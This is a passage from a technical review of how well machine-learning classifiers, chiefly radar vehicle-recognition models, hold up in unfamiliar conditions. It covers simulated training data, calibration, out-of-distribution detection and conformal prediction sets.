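Networks trained on simulated images can perform badly on measured ones. Rainey and colleagues' networks, trained on clean simulated images, scored 11–26% on measured images from one narrow range of angles. Adding noise to the training images raised this to 73–92%. The noise was so heavy that the altered images looked like neither the simulated originals nor the measured images. Presumably it stopped the networks from relying on fine details that were wrong in the simulated images.

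Other researchers have reached almost 95% on SAMPLE's measured images by combining several techniques, but SAMPLE is a relatively easy test. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, object that it shows vehicles only from a 70-degree arc, which leaves out the head-on and side-on views that may be hardest. Its makers also carefully matched each 3D model to the actual vehicle the radar had seen. In earlier work with slightly less favourable conditions, some of the same French researchers found that accuracy fell to 66%. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) says that SAMPLE may also share MSTAR's background problem.

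Camus and colleagues, whose work the French defence ministry funded, made the task harder by using no measured images in training and only one ready-made 3D model from the internet per vehicle type, which they did not adjust to match the real vehicles. They compared two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM searches a vehicle's surface for shapes that produce strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the scene. For every training image, the team's software randomly varied the clutter, the radar's noise and resolution, and the vehicle's position.

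On MSTAR's 3,203 measured test images, networks trained on images from the MOCEM simulator scored 80.6%, and those trained on images from the Salsa simulator scored 86.4%. The 3D models and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the simulators. Training on both sets gave 87.9%. The networks still mistook about a fifth of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, an older tank that looks similar. Treating the two as one type would raise accuracy to 92.1%.

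The networks that scored 87.9% on MSTAR never saw its ground during training, so they could not learn which clutter went with which vehicle. Their score is arguably better evidence of an ability to recognise vehicles than the 99% that others score on the dataset, though it would still fall short of a 90% requirement.

In a follow-up paper, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) examined how the simulated ground affects accuracy. With no simulated radar bounces between vehicle and ground, accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9%. Perfectly flat ground gave 79.4%, and each of nine kinds of rough ground gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. Mixing all nine during training gave 86.5%, or 87% with the combined answers of five networks. Mixing therefore matched the best single surface without developers needing to know in advance which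 surface that was.

The evidence that mixing also helps on other ground comes from simulated test images, where networks trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 points on the others. The measured images cannot confirm this because, as far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field. In the paper comparing the two simulators, the group reported similar results in a blind trial with a different radar and different vehicles, but gave no figures.

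Salsa generated 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card, so producing them is no longer the obstacle. Developers still have to decide what to vary, and they will not think of everything an operation might involve.

### Methods for unseen settings

Domain generalisation is the study of how to train models that work well in settings absent from their training data. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, covers its methods for object detection. This task is harder than the vehicle model's because a detector must find each object in a large scene as well as name it.

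Most methods for helping a model work in new settings follow one of two strategies. Diversification exposes the model to more variety by distorting training images, blending them, or adding simulated scenes with random lighting, textures and backgrounds. Some methods save computing time by altering the network's internal signals instead of the images. Alignment is meant to make the model ignore differences between settings. Developers commonly train a second network to identify which setting an image came from, and adjust the main network until the second one can no longer do so.

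Alignment has given detectors only limited gains, perhaps because objects fill a small part of each scene and the procedure mostly aligns the backgrounds. Newer methods draw on models trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. These models' internal representations depend less on the look of a particular setting. But the pictures are mostly ordinary colour photographs, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to other sensors, such as thermal cameras; the same doubt surely applies to radar.

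Several studies found that adding variety to simulated images helped more than making them look realistic. Adding even a few real images to a simulated training set often improves detection substantially, including detection of military vehicles. Nobody has established why, but a plausible reason is that simulated images contain shortcuts of their own, and a few real examples are enough to teach a model that those shortcuts fail.

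These methods improve average performance but do not provide assurance. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that more varied training does not guarantee coverage of the conditions in which a model will operate, because developers cannot foresee them all. Choosing a better network is not enough either, since some detectors that scored very well in familiar settings did comparatively badly in new ones.

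Developers may be underusing simulated images for testing. In a simulator, a tester can change the weather and hold everything else fixed, so any drop in accuracy must come from the weather. In the field, the light, the ground and the vehicles tend to change at the same time. Hofmeijer and colleagues found much less research on using simulated images for testing than for training. Conclusions from such tests are only as reliable as the simulator.

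### When an opponent chooses the conditions

An ordinary test estimates average performance across conditions. Suppose the vehicle model is used in ten equally common conditions, with an error rate of 1% in nine of them and 51% in the tenth. Its average error rate is 6%, which matches its test score of 94%. An opponent who discovers the tenth condition will create it as often as possible, and the model's accuracy will fall towards 49% even though the model has not changed. Against an opponent, the relevant figure is the highest error rate in any condition the opponent can create.

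The opponent chooses the new setting after the developers have finished the model, and has every reason to make d in the bound large. Shortcuts make the opponent's task easier. If a model relies on the ground around vehicles, parking them somewhere unusual may be enough to defeat it, even if the opponent knows nothing about the model. Opponents are limited, however, because nets, decoys and jamming cost money and get in the way of fighting. To be useful, a worst-case claim therefore has to specify which changes it covers.

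Developers can prepare for some of these changes through adversarial training. A program alters each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered image. The French radar networks were trained this way. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that the technique makes image classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture, which should also help with ordinary shifts. It does not guarantee robustness to kinds of change that were not used in training. For some small, precisely defined changes, a mathematical proof can replace experiments, but few of the changes an opponent could make fit such a definition.

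### The search for a predictive theory

Almost all of this evidence comes from trying a model in new conditions and recording what happened. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is funding an attempt to predict the outcome instead. The programme's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), describes a plan to test whether mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what an AI model will be able to do. The programme concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, rather than radar classifiers, but the underlying problem is much the same. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* web page, a model that answers a question correctly may not do so when someone rewords it.

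The programme works at three levels. At the narrowest, a single problem, researchers must use a theory to predict a model's score on problems that evaluators have held back. DARPA wants these predictions to fall within 5% of the measured value, so for a score of 80% a prediction between 76% and 84% would presumably pass. At the next level, researchers predict performance across a class of problems, such as logical reasoning, and across combinations of skills. At the most ambitious level, they try to identify which model design would best suit a given class of problems. The programme has two planned phases of 18 months each.

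Some teams develop the theories and others check them. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to build software that compares the theorists' predictions with the behaviour of full-scale models. The division makes sense because a theory that holds for a small network in a mathematician's experiment may fail for a large commercial one.

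The programme has produced theory but, so far, little public evidence that the theory predicts anything useful. Two papers with its funding, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), study how models pick up a task from examples in their input. The second examines the match between training tasks and test tasks, which is close to the question a military tester faces, though in a far simpler setting. In July 2026 the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed its first year at a conference in Seoul. The abstract of his talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, says present-day evaluation has "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" and gives no figures for the programme's own predictions. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance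 at ICML 2026* (2026) gives no figures either, but reports that researchers have begun using AI to translate the theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A checked proof rules out mistakes in the derivation, but its assumptions may still not hold for a real model in operation.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, often have to handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Theorists have proved that, for an idealised version of these networks, no algorithm can work out in general how long the training inputs must be to guarantee correct answers on all longer ones. When the numbers have limited precision, as in real computers, the required length is computable but can grow exponentially.

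Even meeting the 5% target might not help much with a new theatre of war. DARPA suggests testing the narrowest level by holding back some problems from an existing set and predicting the scores on them. That is closer to testing the vehicle model on its 3,000 held-back images than to testing it in a different country. Kitware plans to add harder problems from outside the original set, and results on those would be a better guide for armed forces.

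## Confidence scores and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Testers cannot predict how a model will perform in every new condition, so it would help if each answer came with a reliable sign of whether to trust it. Researchers have developed many ways to improve confidence scores and to detect inputs unlike the training data. These methods work well on images that resemble the training data but much less well on other images, where an analyst needs them most.

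### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when an image does not contain enough information to identify an object. If a blurred radar image fits a T-72 and a T-62 equally well, further training will not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The image may be clear, but the training data may have contained no vehicles in snow, or none of this type. Training on such examples would reduce this uncertainty.

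A confidence score of 50% could mean that the image is ambiguous or that the vehicle type was missing from the training data. The operator needs to know which, because the remedies differ. If the image is ambiguous, a second pass from another angle may be enough. If the vehicle type is new to the model, more clear images would only produce more wrong labels, so the operator should send the image to an analyst, and eventually to the developers as a new training example.

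### Where a confidence score comes from

The network first calculates ten numbers called logits, one per vehicle type, which can take any value. A formula called softmax then turns them into scores that add up to 1:

score for type k = e^(logit k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all ten types)

Suppose the logits are 6 for the T-72, 3 for the T-62 and 0 for each of the other eight types. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and 1 for each of the other eight, which add up to 431.5, so the model assigns the T-72 a confidence of 93%.

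This calculation only compares the ten types with each other and does not measure whether the image resembles any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. The model may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars.

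*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence becomes extreme far from the training data in a very common type of network. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. If all the brightness values in an image are multiplied by an ever larger factor, the image eventually enters a region and stays there, so each logit changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows without limit, and softmax turns it into a score approaching 1. This happens for almost any starting image, provided that no two logits have identical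 slopes in a region.

Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Developers can also reduce the problem, for example by training a network to score all classes equally on random noise, as Hein and colleagues did. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. But these remedies are for inputs unlike anything in the training data, and an opponent's new tank will probably look a lot like an old one.

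### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the test images into groups, or bins, by confidence score. For each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

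The vehicle model's 3,000 test images might divide up like this:

| Confidence score | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 2,700 | 2,592 | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Below 0.8 | 100 | 68 | 68% | 70% | 2 points |

The ECE is 0.9 × 3 + 0.067 × 5 + 0.033 × 2, or 3.1 percentage points. The model is overconfident, meaning its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

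Although the ECE is only 3.1 points, 108 of the 180 errors have scores above 0.9. If software sent every image scoring 0.9 or lower to an analyst, the analyst would check 300 images and could catch at most 72 errors.

The measure also depends on how testers choose the bins, and bins with few images make it unreliable. With 100 images in the lowest bin, the margin of error on its accuracy is about ±9 points, so the two-point gap could be due to chance. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for sorting good answers from bad. If the vehicle model gave every answer a score of 94%, matching its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well. It averages the squared difference between each score and its ideal value, which is 1 for the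 correct type and 0 for the rest, so it also penalises uninformative scores.

### Three ways to improve the scores

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. A possible explanation is that a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still lower the loss by pushing its confidence scores towards 1. In one experiment, this made the scores on test images worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so developers interested in accuracy had reason to continue training.

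Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on labelled images held back from training. If T is 1.5, the logits 6, 3 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and confidence in "T-72" falls from 93% to 78%. The order of the types stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Developers may have to choose T again after compressing a network, because compression can change the scores.

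An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately from different random starting values. Each image goes through all of them, and software averages their scores. The ensemble can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty, using a quantity called entropy. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. The relevant formula is:

entropy of the averaged scores = average entropy of each network's scores + disagreement

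Suppose four networks classify an image. If each gives 50% to the T-72 and 50% to the T-62, the average prediction has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, because the image is ambiguous to every network. If two networks give 100% to the T-72 and the other two give 100% to the T-62, the average is again 50% each, with the same one bit of uncertainty. But each network's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks, which makes it epistemic.

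Bayesian methods extend this idea from a few networks to every possible setting of the parameters. They give each setting a probability based on how well it fits the training data and how plausible it was beforehand, then average the predictions according to those probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for millions of parameters, so researchers use approximations. The Laplace approximation trains one network as usual and then fits a bell-shaped distribution around its parameters. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each parameter during training. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network on the same image many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. All three methods average the predictions of many slightly different networks, as an ensemble does.

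| Method | What developers need | Cost in use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-back labelled images and less than a second of computing | Almost none | Adjusted scores |
| Ensemble of five | Five training runs | Five times the computing and memory | Averaged scores and disagreement |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | One trained network and its training data | Small | Averaged scores and disagreement |
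| Variational inference | Special training and about twice the parameters | Several runs per image | Averaged scores and disagreement |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network trained with dropout | Many runs per image | Averaged scores and disagreement |

### Calibration under distribution shift

A temperature chosen on familiar images may be wrong for others. Ovadia and colleagues showed this in 2019 by distorting images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration worsened. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortion but poorly for strong distortion. Ensembles performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits still gave high confidence when tested on a completely different set of images.

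Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent networks, unlike older ones, were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate but had an ECE of 9.4% because its confidence scores were too low. Distorting the photographs lowered the ECE, because distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy and so partly offset the underconfidence.

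Temperature scaling could therefore improve a network's calibration in testing but worsen it in the field. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it also removes the underconfidence that protects such networks when conditions change. Under the strongest distortion, the ECE of EVA, another recent network, was 3.4 percentage points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

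A radar classifier probably resembles the older networks, whose calibration error rises with their classification error. Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern even in the newest designs when they adapted networks to a set of about 10,000 skin images. They attribute the recent networks' robustness to training on vast numbers of similar photographs, but no comparable collection exists for radar.

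*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on remedies. It covers 420 networks trained on eight tasks and tested mostly on real changes, such as a different medical scanner or country, rather than artificial distortion. Ensembles and networks with extensive earlier training were the best calibrated. Developers could also improve a single network's calibration under shift with little effort, by adding unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the calibration images, before choosing the temperature. This worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shift, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images and tended to worsen calibration when used with ensembles.

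*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with lower calibration error than most alternatives at every strength of distortion, again on small photographs. But the changes that matter for radar can be much larger than these distortions. In Shaya's tests on new scenes, accuracy fell by 74 points, so the network's average confidence would have had to fall by the same amount for it to stay calibrated. Testers need labelled images from the new scenes to check whether it did.

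### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 80% sure. That number is generated text and may not match the probabilities inside the network. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

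The best models do better, but not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than random guessing with suitably low confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. This pattern is awkward for military staff, who most need a warning when the question is hard.

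Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for ranking answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its probabilities were far too high, but they were usually higher for the problems it went on to solve. A user could therefore have used them to decide which problems to try first.

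Researchers have had some success in correcting stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. When the language of mathematics questions changed, the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had a calibration error of 8 points, compared with 14 for the model's internal probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on most of the new question sets, though the paper says calibration outside the training domain remains difficult.

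### How detectors score an input

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag images that the model should not classify. A detector calculates one number for each image and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold. Testers usually set the threshold using familiar images, for example so that 5% of them cause a false alarm.

Some detectors use the logits. The simplest raises an alarm when the confidence score is low. Another uses the "energy", which depends on the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. For logits of 6, 3 and eight zeros, the confidence is 93% and the logarithm is about 6.1. Subtracting 5 from every logit would leave the confidence unchanged but lower the logarithm to about 1.1, so the energy contains information that softmax discards.

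Other detectors use features, the numbers that the network calculates just before the logits. These detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes detectors that need a separate model. Some estimate how probable an image is, given the training data. Others reconstruct the image and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

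Detectors that use logits miss any unfamiliar image that produces confident logits, as *CORE* (2026) notes, while the performance of those that use features varies greatly with the network's design. Li and colleagues argue that neither approach measures unfamiliarity. Low confidence shows that no label scored clearly above the others, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous images. Features reflect only what the network needed for its original task. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had not needed to learn what separates a cat from a dog, and a detector that used its features was barely better than chance at flagging dogs.

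Across 14 networks trained on ordinary photographs, detectors that used logits missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the false-alarm rate was 5%. The obvious remedies also had drawbacks:

- Training a network to give even scores on unfamiliar examples improved detection in most tests, but reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- Adding a "none of these" class worked only when the examples used to train it resembled the unfamiliar images that appeared later.
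- Bayesian methods became worse at detection as familiar data accumulated, because the data left less and less doubt about the parameters.

### A test on radar classifiers

Rainey and colleagues tested a detector on the same 50 networks that they had trained on noisy simulated radar images. The detector turns each image into 256 feature values, rescales them to a standard length, and measures the distance to the nearest training example. It flags the image if this distance is greater than for 99% of the training examples. The researchers reported detailed results for four of the networks:

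| Test images | Number | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated images, as in training | 10,000 | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Clean simulated images | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured images | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured images, steeper angle | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | No correct label |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | No correct label |

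The detector flagged every photograph and every noise image, but on radar images of vehicles its alarms predicted classification errors poorly. It flagged far more clean simulated images than measured ones, yet the networks classified the clean images more accurately. At the steeper angle, the detector raised the most alarms for the most accurate of the four networks. It flagged 109 of the 114 images, and the network classified about 80% of those correctly.

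The alarms were of some use. Among the measured images, the four networks were right on 76–92% of unflagged images and 52–78% of flagged ones. Across all 50 networks, though, those that flagged a smaller share of images tended to be more accurate only on this set, and the correlation was weak (0.36). Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

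The experiment did not include an unfamiliar type of military vehicle, the case that matters most for the vehicle model. Detecting a photograph or random noise is much easier than detecting an eleventh vehicle type that resembles one of the ten.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of images show something unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 images, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, would be correct.

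The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the alarms to be correct. The assumption that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images is also optimistic. If it caught 40%, which is better than the average Li and colleagues found at the same false-alarm rate, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If it sends the image to an analyst, the analyst checks 590 images out of 10,000, which may be acceptable. If it makes the aircraft abandon its task, the detector would be unusable. The share of alarms that are correct also changes with the operation. In a new theatre where 20% of images show something unfamiliar, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. Testers therefore have to state how common they expect unfamiliar inputs to be.

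### When detection cannot be learned

Theorists have asked whether better algorithms could remove these limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if an algorithm, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data within a stated range.

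With no restrictions on the data, learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible, because they may overlap with familiar ones. If a new vehicle can produce exactly the same radar image as a T-72, no detector can distinguish the two using the image alone. Even without overlap, detection with a standard type of network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that meeting this condition offers little reassurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

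Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough in general to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can choose how many examples to collect. This is because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where an unfamiliar type of input could lie.

Detection does become learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. This fits the radar results, since photographs and noise are far from any radar image of a vehicle. A military tester cannot assume such a distance for an opponent's new tank, particularly one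 that shares a hull with an older tank.

### Whether people use the signals well

Military users particularly need these signals. *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a research summary from IBM, universities, and British and American military laboratories, notes that soldiers may have to rely on a partner nation's AI system at short notice, while opponents change their tactics. Soldiers in this position have no time to learn the system's weaknesses from experience. The summary recommends that systems show the basis for their answers and the limits of what they have learned, in a form suited to each user's role. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability, among the critical areas to test.

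People respond to confidence signals, but their decisions do not necessarily improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, yet made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI system, so they could not correct it when its confidence was low. The paper also reviews work in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept answers in general but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

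In two other experiments, people's confidence followed the evidence only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw answers from a system that the researchers described as about 76% accurate. Their accuracy rose to only 50%, so they would probably have done better to copy the system every time. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

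The vehicle model's low-confidence images would therefore be worth sending to an analyst only if the analyst can classify them more accurately than the model. That is plausible when the analyst has another sensor or knows which units are in the area, and less so when they have only the same blurred image. Testers can check by having analysts classify the same images with and without the model's scores. They should include plenty of images that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because the analyst cannot spot those errors from the scores.

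## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

A model that reports 90% confidence is not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee, but for a list of answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. The set might be "T-72 or T-62", and it contains the correct type with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering the method in the 1990s. The method works with any trained model, however badly calibrated. Its guarantee holds only on average, and only if new images come from the same source as the images that developers used to set up the method.

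### Building a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, needs a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training. Suppose the makers of the vehicle model have 999 of them. For each image, they calculate a nonconformity score, which is high when the correct label fits the model's output badly. A simple score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct vehicle type. For an image of a T-72, the score is 0.07 if the model's confidence in "T-72" is 93%, and 0.98 if it is 2%.

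The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the cut-off. For n calibration images and coverage of 1 − α, its position in the list is:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 1,000 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If the model's confidence has the same spread on the calibration images as on its 3,000 test images, the cut-off is about 0.17. The prediction set for a new image contains every type that scores 0.17 or less, which is a confidence of at least 83%.

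Only one type can reach 83%, so each set has one label or none, and about 5% of sets are empty. Some are empty because the model is right 94% of the time, and the method brings coverage down to 90% by withholding the least confident answers. Sets with several labels appear when the target is higher than the model's accuracy. For 97% coverage, the cut-off is the 970th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every type with a confidence of at least 4%, so an image with 93% for the T-72 and 5% for the T-62 gets both labels.

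### Why the guarantee holds

The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. If someone shuffled all 1,000 together, their scores would give no clue as to which image was the new one. Images drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) gives the theorem in this form:

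1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the correct label ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. With 999 calibration images, coverage is between 90% and 90.1%.

The guarantee can be proved by counting. The set contains the correct type if that type's score for the new image is no higher than the cut-off. Because the images are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. It is at or below the cut-off in the first 900 positions, so the probability that the set contains the correct type is 900/1,000.

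This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, points out that even random scores would give the right coverage, though the sets would be random collections of labels. But developers must finish the model before they use the calibration images, because adjusting the model to fit those images would make their scores unrepresentatively low. A compressed copy of the model needs a new cut-off, and Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, found that the compression method affects the size of the sets.

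The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets developers might have collected. As *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes, coverage with any one set can differ noticeably from the target if the set is small. Coverage will usually be between 88% and 92% with 999 independent images, but between about 83% and 95% with 99. It can differ even more from the target if the calibration images come from a single radar pass, because they are not exchangeable with an image from a later pass.

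### When operational images differ

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose trees and camouflage nets make the model less confident, so that the correct type scores above 0.17 in 30% of operational images. Coverage is then 70%, and the operator can't tell which sets omit the correct type. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage met the target on images from the original source but not on images from a different one, and that a change in class frequencies could also break the guarantee.

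*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on the loss of coverage. Swapping the new image with a calibration image can change the probability distribution of the list of scores, and the loss is at most the average size of that change over all such swaps. Like the bound on errors in a new setting, this limit is hard to estimate before an operation.

An eleventh vehicle type is worse still, because no set can contain the right label. The best outcome would be an empty set. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested this on spectra of exploding stars and similar events. With a 90% target, 77.5% of objects from unfamiliar classes received a single label, which was necessarily wrong, compared with 89% of familiar objects. Lowering the target to 80% gave 40% of the unfamiliar objects an empty set, but a lower target also means that more of the familiar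 objects' sets omit the right label.

### Restoring coverage after a shift

If the mix of conditions is the only thing that has changed, developers can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new ones. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show snow, but half of the operational images will. Each snow image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The cut-off is the score at which the running total of weights, rather than the count of images, reaches 90%. Weighting makes the cut-off less precise, because the 999 weighted images carry only about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

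Weighting can be done with unlabelled images from the new area, and an air force could have enough to estimate the new mix after a few flights. It would be much harder to justify the method's assumption that an image with a given appearance is as likely to show a T-72 in the new area as in the old one. Weighting also can't help with snow if the calibration set contains no images of it.

*Weighted Conformal Classification for Hyperspectral Mineral Mapping* (Bernardini, 2026) shows how difficult the result is to check. A model trained on laboratory measurements of minerals classified an aerial image of a mining district in Nevada. With a 95% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction gave empty sets for 22.9% of the pixels, and weighting left no empty sets. But nobody had recorded the true mineral at each pixel, so Bernardini could not measure whether coverage had returned to 95%. A commander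 in a new theatre would also lack the labelled data needed to check coverage.

Online adjustment makes no assumption about how conditions change, but it needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. The program lowers α after a miss, which makes later sets larger, and raises it slightly after a success:

new α = old α + 0.01 × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001, so these changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. The adjustments control the share of misses over a long run, but an individual image could still have a much higher chance of a miss.

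Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested these methods on a terrain classifier for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They calibrated it on simulated images and tested it on photographs. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both returned all five labels every time, which achieves 100% coverage but gives the operator no information. This happened because the classifier's extreme confidence scores pushed the cut-off to its maximum, and the same thing happened on simulated test images. Online adjustment achieved 90.7% coverage with an average of 3.52 labels.

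The program had the correct label for every photograph in that test, which military users will rarely have. Confirmation of a vehicle's type may take days, and it may come only for vehicles that troops later reach or photograph up close, which are unlikely to be a representative sample. Exercises are a more promising source of labels, because the organisers know where their own vehicles are.

The most reliable way to restore coverage is to collect a new calibration set. In the medical study, 1,000 labelled images from the new source were enough. A hospital could easily collect that many, but an armed force that has just encountered an opponent's new equipment might not be able to.

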